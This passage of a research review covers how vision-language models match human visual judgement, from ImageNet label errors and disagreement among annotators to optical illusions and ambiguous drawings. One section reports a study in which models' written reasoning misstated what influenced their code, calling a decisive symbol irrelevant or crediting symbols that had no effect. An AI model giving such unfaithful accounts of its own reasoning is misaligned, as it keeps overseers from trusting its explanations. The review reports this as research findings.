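| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Asking for reasoning added 12 to 18 points, and fine-tuning added only another 1 to 5. Prompting was much less effective for counting a dog's legs, possibly because a model has to get the number of legs on an altered dog from the picture, whereas it can compare a lizard, a dog and a fern in words once it has recognised them. All the models remained well below the human ceiling, which E and colleagues put at 68.7%.

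Telling the model which criterion to use did not help. Martin Hebart and colleagues had earlier used the human data to derive 66 properties that influence people's choices, such as "metallic or artificial" and "animal-related". For each triplet, E and colleagues removed one property at a time from a statistical model of the choices to find which one most affected its prediction. When the prompt named that property, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. When the prompt listed all 66 properties, its accuracy was 52.7%.

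Part of this drop comes from answers that the model never finished. In one case it described a rabbit as not metallic, not artificial, not food-related and so on until it reached the length limit. The researchers also tried these prompts only on the model with 4 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows that the prompts worked badly with a small model, but not that people's criteria are useless as instructions.

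The fine-tuning data also named the property, in an explanation written by another language model. For a corset, a slice of bacon and a piggy bank, the human answer was the corset and the property was "food-related". In the explanation, the piggy bank is connected to food because savings can buy bacon. A stronger model rated only 70% of a sample of the explanations as logically valid. Even so, the explanations seem to help. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.3% after training on them. Training on the answers alone gave 56.2%, which was no better than step-by-step prompting.

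Effects on other abilities were mixed here too. All three Qwen3-VL models improved by 3 to 4 points on MMMU, a test of academic questions with pictures. On MMBench, a broader test, the largest model's score fell from 87.4% to 83.9%, and the smallest model's score on questions about spatial relationships fell from 66.7% to 49.4%.

### Similar in what respect?

AligNet gives each pair of pictures a single similarity, whatever the reason for comparing them. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with AligNet, lets the similarity depend on another picture that serves as context. In one example, the task is to pick the odd one out from pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog, since the other two are vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context,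 the human answer was the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

In their method, the context picture sets the weight of each feature in the comparison, so "contains an animal" counts for more when the context is a deer. This raised accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignores context, and encoders already tuned with AligNet also improved. However, the human data came from a different task, in which people chose the two pictures most similar to a central one. They may have chosen the dog and the cart because each resembled the deer, without comparing the two with each other.

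Another option is to state in words which aspect of the pictures to compare. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collected separate odd-one-out judgements of the same three pictures for overall similarity and for different visual aspects. A user could then ask for the aspect that matters, as with the prompts for foreground or text.

It also matters whose judgements go into the training. The participants in the Levels study were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50, recruited online. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people in other cultures may organise things differently, and that perfect agreement with human judgement "may not always be desirable". Two of the 66 properties that E and colleagues use are "feminine (stereotypical)" and "masculine (stereotypical)". A model trained to compare objects as people do may therefore learn to group some of them by gender, even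 though no one in the THINGS study had to write down a stereotype.

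## Errors and disagreements in ImageNet's labels

In the odd-one-out task, the majority's choice counts as correct because there is nothing else to check an answer against. ImageNet's labels, by contrast, are supposed to be facts, such as whether a photograph shows a school bus. Many are wrong or incomplete, so a model's correct answer can be marked wrong. Several groups of researchers have tried to correct the labels. They also found pictures on which careful people still disagree, and some of these have no single correct label.

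### One label per photograph

Researchers usually score image classifiers on 50,000 validation pictures from the ImageNet competition, which are kept out of the training set. Each picture has only one label, the category name that ImageNet's creators searched for to find it and that crowdworkers confirmed.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) traces three kinds of fault to this procedure. One is that many pictures show several things, but the label names only one. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. All of these are ImageNet categories, but a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong under the original labels.

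The yes-or-no question also kept workers from seeing better labels. A worker asked whether a picture of a school bus shows a passenger car may well say yes, without knowing that ImageNet has a separate category for school buses. A few categories are also duplicates, so nobody can reliably tell pictures of "sunglass" from those of "sunglasses", or "laptop" from "notebook".

Models can learn to predict which label the search used. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original one for about 30% of the pictures labelled "desktop computer", but two strong classifiers matched it for 71%. They had presumably learned to do this from their training pictures, which came from the same kind of search. Predicting the search's label raises a model's score without making it better at recognising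 objects.

### Relabelling the photographs

Checking 50,000 pictures against 1,000 categories would take 50 million yes-or-no judgements, so the relabelling projects used models to narrow the choice. Beyer and colleagues collected suggestions from 19 classifiers and found that six of them were enough to cover 97% of the labels that experts had given to a sample of pictures. The researchers kept the original label where the classifiers all agreed with it. Crowdworkers checked the other 24,889 pictures, with five people judging each suggestion. They saw up to eight suggested labels side by side, so they could now compare "school bus" with "passenger car".

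The researchers combined the five answers using Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates how often each worker makes mistakes and gives more weight to the reliable ones. A plain majority vote did worse against the experts' labels. About 91% of the labels it accepted were correct, but it missed 28% of the correct labels.

The new answer key has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and an answer is correct if it matches any of a picture's labels. The other 3,163 pictures received no label and were excluded from the test. Each extra point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half, so some of the apparent progress probably came from matching quirks of the original labels.

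Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, flagged 5,440 pictures for which a classifier, ResNet-50, predicted a different label from the original with high confidence. Five crowdworkers then compared the two labels for each picture. For 2,916 pictures, or 5.8% of the whole set, fewer than three of the five accepted the original. But experts who checked a sample of the unflagged pictures found fault with the labels of 16% of them, mostly because a second label also applied, which brings the total share of faulty labels closer to 20%.

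Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the 1,428 pictures for which most workers preferred the new label, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the systematic errors in the labels.

That may be true, but the comparison itself causes part of the reversal. The original label is wrong for all of these pictures, so every answer that matched it becomes an error under the new label. The replacement labels were also suggested by ResNet-50, which favours that network (it rose from 20th place to second) and probably the smaller, related ResNet-18. The stable overall ranking is more dependable than the reversal.

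By 2022, the best models' remaining errors were often too subtle for crowdworkers to judge. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five experts review all 676 apparent mistakes that one large classifier had made on a set of 20,000 ImageNet pictures, which already allowed several labels per picture. One picture showed an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" and which the classifier had called "bagel". In another, the classifier had called a yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same model of car.

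When panel members disagreed about a new prediction, they discussed it, and the minority could make its case before the final vote. The panel judged 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes to be correct, unclear or the fault of the label, which raised the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. However, the panel reviewed only the answers that the old key had marked wrong, so its review could hardly have lowered the score. About 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes were ones most people would find obvious, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle.

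### Current models on the corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 pictures again, with seven annotators they had trained. The annotators worked through groups of related categories, revised unclear definitions and drew a box around each object. The researchers found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

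They also gave more than one label to 33.3% of the pictures, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier projects. The difference is partly due to how hard people looked. The annotators at first tried to label everything, including a sock that they could recognise only after zooming in on a picture of a fountain. The labels then depended on each person's patience, so the researchers decided to label only objects that a viewer notices immediately. Even a correct set of labels therefore depends on a decision about which objects are worth mentioning.

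The table gives the accuracy of five models on the pictures with at least one valid label. GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are vision-language models. SigLIP 2 is a CLIP-type model, and EVA-02 is a classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 86.7% | 89.0% |
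| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The vision-language models gained five to six points, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing, probably because it had already learned how ImageNet's creators label pictures. GPT-5.4 was right on 46.1% of the pictures whose one valid label differed from the original, and EVA-02 was right on 35.6%.

Some of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since any of several labels now counts as correct. To control for this, Volkov and colleagues took crops from the pictures, each containing exactly one labelled object. EVA-02's lead over Gemma 4 shrank from 16 points to 12. So the original labels made the vision-language models look weaker at this task than they are, but did not cause the whole gap.

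### How the answer format changes the score

Scoring a vision-language model on ImageNet requires a program to match the model's answer to one of the 1,000 categories. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), members of the same group measured how much the question format affects accuracy. They gave GPT-4o one picture from each of 625 categories and scored it with the original labels. When it had to choose between the right label and three random ones, its accuracy was 99.6%. Accuracy fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were categories that EVA-02 often confuses with the right one, and to 74.7% when GPT-4o chose from all 1,000 categories.

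The format therefore changed GPT-4o's score by 25 points. Correcting the labels raised its score by 6 points on the full set of 31,250 pictures, and some of that gain may come from a rule that accepted any answer for pictures with no valid label.

Models given ImageNet's list of 1,000 categories don't always choose from it. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, gave an answer outside the list for 26.8% of the pictures. It scored 43.4% when Kisel and colleagues marked all such answers wrong, and 52.7% when a program replaced each one with the category name closest in meaning. It scored highest, at 62.0%, when it could name the object freely and the program then found the closest category. GPT-4o did better with the list, scoring 76.4% with it and 70.9% without, so the choice of format can change which model looks better, or by how much.

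The researchers also asked annotators to look again at difficult pictures, with anonymous suggestions from GPT-4o and other sources. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators' first labels, they adopted its answer in about half the cases, either alone or alongside their own. This probably made the labels more accurate, because people had to approve every change. But suggestions can influence annotators, and a model tends to score well on labels that include its suggestions. With the revised labels, GPT-4o's accuracy on these pictures rose from about 34% to 55%.

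### When people give different answers

Relabelling usually ends with a decision on which labels to accept. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, instead kept the full spread of people's answers. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories, such as cat and truck. They collected 511,400 judgements of its 10,000 test pictures from 2,571 people, about 51 per picture, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H.

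Suppose that 70% of people say a blurry picture shows a cat and 30% say it shows a dog. Majority scoring treats "cat" as the only right answer. Cross-entropy instead compares all of a model's probabilities with the human split:

cross-entropy = −[0.7 × ln p(cat) + 0.3 × ln p(dog)].

Lower is better. The two rules rank these three invented models differently:

| Model | p(cat) | p(dog) | Majority scoring | Cross-entropy |
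|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | Right | 1.39 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | 0.61 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | Wrong | 0.74 |

Model C is wrong by majority scoring but beats model A on cross-entropy, because A assigns very little probability to an answer that three in ten people gave. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.61, which a model gets by reproducing the human split exactly. The amount by which a model exceeds 0.61 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure used in training AligNet's students. Training on the single label "cat" would push a model towards A's near-certainty.

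Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network once on ordinary labels and once on the spread of labels that people gave each picture. Training on the spread raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures. On less similar pictures, such as zebras that the networks had to classify as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. These gains are small, but the networks also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Each network trained on only 9,000 pictures, so the benefit might be smaller with more data.

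Collecting many answers for each picture can also correct a wrong label, so it is hard to tell whether training on the spread of answers helps because of the spread itself or because of the corrections. In CIFAR-10, corrections probably explain little of the gain, since Northcutt and colleagues confirmed only 54 errors in the same 10,000 pictures. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects using pictures of handwritten digits. About six people per picture answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the full spread of answers.

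One set consisted of artificially ambiguous digits, whose original labels came from a model. The human majority disagreed with about a third of these labels. On pictures where all the annotators agreed, switching to the majority label raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points. On pictures where they disagreed, it added only 1 to 4 points, and training on the spread of their labels added another 4 to 6.

The spread had a clearer effect on the networks' probabilities. For the most capable network, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from people's answers on disputed pictures fell from 0.91 with majority labels to 0.48 with the spread. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that six good answers per picture are enough for this benefit, but they tested this mainly on digits. CIFAR-10H has 51 answers per picture.

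People can split between two answers when only one is true. The animal in the blurry photograph was either a cat or a dog, and Peterson and colleagues chose tiny pictures partly because people would disagree more about them. That disagreement is useful for teaching a model when to be unsure, but finding out which animal it was requires a sharper picture. Similarly, the labels in MNIST, the ordinary set of handwritten digits that Pavlovic and colleagues also used, record what the writer meant. If the writer of an address meant a 7 but most readers see a 1, a mail sorter that uses the majority's answer will send the letter to the wrong place.

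### Descriptions in different languages

Two people can also describe the same picture differently without either being wrong. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023) compared captions in seven languages for 3,600 pictures, after translating them all into English. On average, the captions from any two languages shared only 63.1% of the objects and 39.5% of the relations between objects.

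Two speakers of one language will also mention different things, so the researchers compared sets of captions in one language with sets in three. The single-language sets included an average of 2.98 different objects per picture, compared with 4.35 for the three-language sets. Language or culture therefore seems to add variation beyond the differences between individuals. A model that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on translated Japanese captions also matched other Japanese captions better (0.27 out of 1) than English ones (0.23).

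*Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) reports that people in every language studied consistently mention humans and animals and seldom mention clothing accessories, while mentions of landscape vary a lot. The preference for everyday names such as "dog" also held in every language.

Psychologists have found that Japanese viewers pay more attention to the background of a scene than Americans do. In *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, Sabir, Gasper and colleagues (2025) looked for the same difference in models by checking whether captions started with the background or an object. On 5,000 photographs, GPT-4o started with the background in 19.8% of its English captions and 28.6% of its Japanese ones.

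The researchers attribute this partly to culture, but their control suggests that grammar matters more. Among captions written by people, 12.3% of the English ones and 27.5% of the Japanese ones started with the background. When the English captions were machine-translated into Japanese, the share was also 27.5%, even though English speakers had written the originals. The program that classified the captions was also unreliable. In a sample of 200 of GPT-4o's Japanese captions, it counted 29% as starting with the background, while native speakers counted about 18%.

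Paintings give a better test, because two groups can judge the same picture and choose from the same list of emotions. *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of works, each judged by five English speakers and five Chinese speakers. The study kept only works for which at least three of the five people in a group agreed. For some of these, most English speakers chose a positive emotion and most Chinese speakers a negative one, or the reverse.

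The researchers measured whose answers a model resembles by dividing its accuracy on Western examples by its accuracy on East Asian ones. A result of 1 means no bias, and a model that is right on 60% of the Western examples and 40% of the East Asian ones gets 1.5. Nearly all the models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, were biased towards the West on the paintings, object naming and question answering.

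Prompting in Chinese did not consistently reduce the bias. Ananthram and colleagues then built comparable models from two language models, one trained mainly on English text and the other on English and Chinese. Using the bilingual language model led to less bias, even with English prompts, and made Chinese prompts more effective. A prompt can evidently bring out a group's way of seeing only if the model has learned enough about it from that group's texts.

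Translating English captions does not supply this knowledge. Some German speakers would recognise a Heuriger bench where English speakers see a table, but a translated caption would still mention a table. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) describes using a model to rewrite the English captions before translation, guided by examples of how native speakers' captions differ. Training on the rewritten captions improved mean recall, a measure of how well a model matches pictures with captions, by up to 2.7 points.

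### Combining the answers

The percentages alone don't show why people disagree. Suppose 70 English speakers all find a painting peaceful and 30 Chinese speakers all find it sad. Their answers split 70/30, like those for the blurry cat, even though everyone was sure. A model trained on the combined split would match neither group. For this painting it makes more sense to keep a separate answer for each group, as Ananthram and colleagues do.

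Using a single label for everyone assumes that there is one correct answer. This assumption has long dominated machine learning, according to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), and it is reasonable for a photograph of a school bus. When it holds, majority voting removes careless errors, but not errors that most people share. For example, an ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" actually shows a sidewinder, a different species that looks almost identical. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowdworkers' for such fine distinctions.

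Vasudevan and colleagues defend having panels discuss labels, because a single member often noticed evidence that the others had missed. But a panel can agree on a mistake if its members have similar backgrounds. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own annotators, who all came from Europe and had to use online material to learn what counts as an abaya.

Peterson and colleagues prefer the full spread of answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) goes further and argues that disagreement is worth preserving for its own sake when it comes from real ambiguity or from people's values. It cites an analysis of two human-preference datasets in which people disagreed about more than 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely annotation errors. Both datasets contain text, so the proportions may not hold for image labels.

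The full spread also preserves careless clicks, which researchers need to remove. Peterson and colleagues inserted an obvious picture after every 20 pictures and excluded the 14 people who got too many of the obvious ones wrong. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of how people judge whether one sentence follows from another, uses a stricter method. Annotators explain their labels and later check whether their explanations make sense. A label is probably an error if the person who gave it rejects their own earlier reasoning. If annotators still accept their reasoning, the disagreement between them is probably real. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) tests statistically whether a set of labels is consistent with one shared truth, and uses the result to recommend a single label, the full spread or individual answers.

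The same distinction applies to Vasudevan and colleagues' panel. A member who changed her vote on the taxi after noticing the bridge she had missed would have been correcting an error, but one who looked closely at the unbaked bagel and still called it dough would have had a different idea of when dough becomes a bagel.

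## Optical illusions and ambiguous pictures

The people who relabelled ImageNet assumed that when several careful viewers agree on what a photograph shows, they are probably right. Optical illusions are an exception, because nearly everyone agrees on an answer that measurement would show to be wrong. With ambiguous pictures, one person can see two things in turn, and neither is a mistake. In both cases, evaluators must decide whether a model's answer should match the picture or the viewer before scoring it.

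### Two equal lines and a duck-rabbit

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of the same length. One ends in ordinary arrowheads, whose strokes fold back along the line. The other ends in strokes that point outwards, which make it look longer, even to someone who has just measured both. Foley (2026), in *This optical illusion has stumped scientists for decades*, reports that the illusion probably doesn't work for the reason people had thought, so no settled theory predicts whether a model should see it too.

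One way to measure the illusion is to have a viewer adjust a plain line until it looks as long as the one with the strokes:

illusion strength = (length of the matching line − true length) / true length.

If the line with outward strokes is 10 cm long and a viewer sets the plain line to 11 cm to match it, the strength of the illusion is 10%. A model that checks the length of machine parts should have a strength of 0%, but one that tells a designer whether two bars on a poster will look equal should come close to 10%. The questions for these two tasks differ by one word: "Which line is longer?" and "Which line looks longer?"

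The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a head with two long shapes on one side, which can be seen as a duck's beak or a rabbit's ears. There is only ink on paper, and no fact about the scene settles which animal it is, so "a duck" and "a rabbit" are both acceptable answers. "A drawing that can be seen as either" is more complete, but it isn't what most people would say at first glance. A test that accepts only the most common first answer would mark many people wrong.

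### From 2023 to the tests of 2026

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, tested whether vision-language models have the same illusions as people, using four tasks and five types of illusion. Overall agreement with people was low, but larger models were closer to human perception and more easily fooled. A larger model can therefore score better or worse than a smaller one, depending on whether the answer key is based on what people see or on the picture's measured properties.

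That study used only 16 original pictures and 100 edited versions of them, and it tested three families of models that are long out of date. Newer tests are larger and mostly use the facts as their standard.

*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions. Many are about classic illusions, such as still patterns that seem to move or shapes of the same size that look unequal. Almost a quarter are about anomalies, such as a hand with six fingers. People answered 93.3% of the questions correctly, so a viewer can see through most of these illusions with some thought. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of more than 20 models, averaged 69.2%.

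The table gives the results by category. Another model judged whether each answer was right. In the "No picture" column, GPT-4 Turbo answered from the text alone.

| Category | Guessing | No picture | o4-mini | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 28.4% | 25.9% | 28.2% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Motion | 32.7% | 88.0% | 94.9% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Gestalt (seeing a whole in separate parts) | 23.1% | 35.0% | 26.8% | 83.8% | 96.6% |
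| Geometry and space | 29.6% | 61.1% | 97.2% | 89.9% | 98.8% |
| General illusions | 32.6% | 24.8% | 61.2% | 67.9% | 91.5% |
| Anomalies | 28.5% | 2.9% | 24.0% | 44.5% | 87.5% |

The motion scores are weak evidence about vision, because a text-only model can presumably tell that the question is about a famous kind of illusion and that the picture is still. InternVL3.5 scored 82.7% on motion with 8 billion parameters and 4.5% with 38 billion. A score so far below chance means that the larger model consistently picked a wrong option, perhaps the one that described how the picture looks. If so, the two models differed mainly in whether they judged answers by how the picture looks or by what it actually is, and less in what they saw.

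High scores on the geometry questions need similar caution, because the text alone was enough for 61%. Models also tend to answer from memory when someone alters a well-known illusion so that the usual answer is wrong, as they did on VLMBias. The colour and anomaly questions are harder to answer from text, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 29 points below people on colour and 43 points below them on anomalies.

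The 69.2% also depends on the scoring method, because it averages two ways of reading the models' answers. Gemini 3 Pro would average about 65% with only automatic matching of the chosen letter and about 74% with only the judging model.

Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step made no real difference. It scored 55.0% without the instruction and 54.9% or 54.3% with it, depending on the wording. Hou and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify what a model already expects, but a change this small shows only that reasoning did not help.

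### A mug that looks upside down

Photographs can mislead by accident. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph of a mug full of milk, in which the white surface looks like the bottom of an upturned mug. When a model was asked to plan how to put a straw in the mug, its first step was to flip the mug over, which would spill the milk.

MSIBench is a test built from 904 such photographs. Each has true-or-false and open questions, and 107 also have a goal that the model must plan steps to reach. The researchers left out pictures with more than one valid interpretation, so the standard for a correct answer is always the physical state of the scene.

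The commercial models averaged 62.6% accuracy across the settings tested on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives about 50%. They averaged 61.6% on open questions and 44.7% on planning. The open models averaged 54.5%, 48.4% and 29.1%, in that order. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best by a wide margin, with 80.7%, 85.5% and 63.6%. Another Gemini model drafted the questions and judged the free-form answers, which may have favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash slightly. However, people checked the questions, and the true-or-false answers could be scored without a judge.

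More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5.5 gained 13 points on planning at its highest reasoning setting, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lost almost 6 points when it reasoned before answering.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the errors of one model, Grok 4.1 Fast. In 45.8% of them, the model missed or misjudged the relevant evidence, such as by mistaking a background cat's ear for another cat's fur. In 33.7%, it detected the evidence but connected it wrongly, as when it interpreted a shadow on a hippo as a harness. In 20.5%, it got the layout of the scene wrong. For example, it mistook the wall at the bottom of a photograph rotated 90 degrees for a floor. These shares might be quite different for a stronger model.

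### Changing the picture or the words

Researchers can test what makes a model switch from one interpretation of an ambiguous picture to the other, although they can't count either interpretation as an error. For *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) collected 29 ambiguous pictures, including the duck-rabbit, a vase whose outline also forms two faces, and a wire cube that can be seen from above or below. They made 121 altered versions of each picture by changing its brightness, tint, resolution or rotation. They then compared the probabilities that twelve models gave to the two possible labels for each version.

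Changing the brightness, tint or resolution of an ambiguous picture hardly affected which interpretation most models preferred. Rotation was the main exception, and changed the answers considerably more than colour did. Even when the tint was so strong that the whole picture became one colour, most models' preferences stayed similar, so much of the preference must have come from the language model. Models with the same image training but different language models sometimes favoured opposite interpretations.

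The researchers conclude that the text matters more than the image, but in their averages, nearly all of the text's effect came from replacing the labels with synonyms. This raised the probability of the duck from 61% to 81% and lowered the probability that a reversible staircase was upright from 64% to 40%. Rewording the question but keeping the original labels left the duck at 61% and changed no picture's average by more than about 7 percentage points. Individual models may have changed more, in opposite directions that cancelled out in the averages.

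A synonym can also change the score without changing how a model interprets the drawing, because a language model assigns some words a higher probability than others regardless of the picture. People named the duck first 89% of the time, which corresponds to eight answers out of nine, so the figure is a weak standard.

Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, looked more closely at how five models of the LLaVA family respond to the duck-rabbit. The researchers also generated 50 new pictures that look like a duck one way up and a rabbit when turned 90 degrees, because models may have memorized such a famous drawing.

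All five models favoured the duck in the original drawing, but rotating it slightly made the rabbit more probable. Adding a red circle near the rabbit's mouth also made the models favour the rabbit, and adding one near the duck's beak made them favour the duck. This roughly matches where people look when they report each animal. Rotation also reversed the answer at some angle on 37 to 44 of the new pictures, depending on the model, so the effect does not depend on remembering the original.

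Adding "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" to the question also made the rabbit much more probable, though the letter hint works partly by restricting which word can come next. When the picture showed only a duck, the same hints almost never produced a rabbit. The hints could therefore shift the answer from one interpretation the picture supported to another, but not to one it didn't support.

The models also named one animal at a time, as people do. When asked to list every animal in the new ambiguous pictures, they gave at most about 10% of the probability to answers with more than one animal, compared with at least 98% for pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side. They counted one object in the ambiguous pictures and two in the side-by-side pictures. For a drawing that can be seen as a raven or a bear, three models were less sure that there was only one object, and they often named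 both animals.

To see how this happens inside the models, Takatsuki and colleagues measured how much each component contributed to the scores for "bird" and "rabbit", and swapped internal values between runs. The visual tokens contained evidence for both animals. Both scores rose in the later layers of the language model, mostly because of attention to those tokens. The researchers found that changes to the picture and to the wording acted through distinct pathways.

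That helps to reconcile the two studies. If a red circle and a hint about Easter affect different parts of the computation, a weak effect from one doesn't predict a weak effect from the other, and a tint may fail because it favours neither animal. However, all five models use the same CLIP encoder and are small by current standards, so the detailed tracing results may not apply to newer designs.

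### A heart in a programming task

A picture can also influence an answer that has nothing to do with what the picture shows. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, a Google DeepMind study, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models the simple programming task of visiting every item in a branching data structure in order. A correct program can use either recursion, where a function calls itself on smaller parts of the problem, or iteration, where the program repeats a loop.

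Without a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always chose iteration. When the researchers added a red heart and told the models to look at it, both chose recursion every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro used recursion in 40% of its solutions without a picture and in 90% with a yellow check mark.

The researchers tried 288 combinations of shape and colour. Triangles and circles also pushed Claude towards recursion, while a branching arrow, which looks more like recursion to a person, did not. Photographs, random noise and most written descriptions, such as "an image of a pink heart", had little or no effect, even when the descriptions were repeated to fill about as many tokens as the picture. Rotating a symbol weakened its effect. The models therefore seem to respond to the recognisable shape, but differently from how they respond to its name.

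The models' explanations often misreported this influence. When a symbol had changed Gemini's share of recursive solutions by at least 10 percentage points, 71.5% of its written reasoning still called the symbol irrelevant. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because some of those statements may have been accurate. With about 20 solutions per symbol and a starting share of 40%, chance alone would often produce a 10-point change. Chance can't explain the other two models' shift from never to always. GPT-5.4 also made the opposite error. In 74.7% of its reasoning, it credited symbols that had made no difference.

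Seven people guessed whether the most effective symbols led the models to use recursion or iteration. They were right about 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, and mostly associated hearts with iteration. But the participants said what the symbols suggested to them, while the models wrote programs, and nobody tested whether seeing a heart on the screen also affects human programmers. When Tartaglini and colleagues asked the models directly what each symbol meant, the answers also matched the models' behaviour poorly. When a model had to pick a symbol that would make another copy of itself use recursion, it tended to send spirals and arrows, which people understood about 67% of the time. The models' stated associations are thus fairly ordinary, and the surprising ones appear only in the programs they write.

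Checking the programs against an answer key would not detect any of this, because every program was correct. The standard here is the expectation that a heart should not affect how a model writes code, which most users would never think to state. The researchers see a practical risk for models that work from screenshots full of icons, though they tested only artificial tasks.

### Should a model share people's illusions?

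Illusions would be a problem in machines that measure or handle objects. A robot that handles a mug has to know which way up it is, and a camera that inspects machine parts is unreliable if the shape of a part's ends changes how long it appears. Lana Sinapayen, who studies illusions at Sony Computer Science Laboratories, told Communications of the ACM that illusions are "a type of failure of perception in the human visual system". On this view, copying them into a machine would only add errors.

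Sinapayen also finds it interesting when an AI fails the same way people do, and some tasks require an AI that does. A designer needs to know which of two equal bars will look longer to customers. Someone who can't see a poster may ask what other people notice in it, and a model that reports only measured lengths would leave out the effect the artist intended. Psychologists who use models to study human vision need models that make human mistakes.

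Accuracy and likeness to people can also go together. York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision* describes research on lightness, the ability to judge how light a surface is whatever the lighting. A white shirt in shadow may send less light to a camera than a grey one in the sun, so a system has to allow for the shadow to judge the shirts correctly. A model trained to judge the true lightness of surfaces was subject to many of the same illusions as people, although its training had not included any. Some illusions may be a side effect of a correction for lighting that is usually right, and training a model to resist them could make it worse at judging lightness.

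Other illusions do not appear in a vision model simply because it is accurate. After watching something move in one direction for a while, people see a stationary object as shifted in the opposite direction. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (2026), Kohitij Kar of York University used this effect to compare people's reports of an object's position with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The position decoded from the monkeys' neurons shifted in the same way as people's reports.

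Several kinds of artificial network, including ones designed for video, encoded the object's position accurately, without this shift. That accuracy is an advantage for a system that tracks objects, but it means the networks' output incorrectly predicts where a viewer would point.

### Switching between the two

Ideally, one model would give either the measured or the apparent length on request. The closest evidence on whether a prompt is enough to achieve this comes from Yang and colleagues, who tried to make models better at recognising the true state of a scene. They prompted the models to inspect the evidence, work out how the objects relate and then infer what is physically there. This raised the average score of three commercial models by 9.6 points, and GPT-5.5's by 15.8.

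Three small open models gained only 2.8 points on average. Fine-tuning helped them much more:

| Model | Gain from the prompt | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5 points | 20.4 points |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 4.4 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.5 points | 14.9 points |

The fine-tuning used 1,630 exercises in describing scenes, locating objects and planning actions, and included no direct questions about illusions. But 600 of the 1,000 training pictures came from the same collection as the test pictures, so the models may also have learned what deceptive photographs tend to look like. The prompt and fine-tuning tests used different numbers of pictures, though this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

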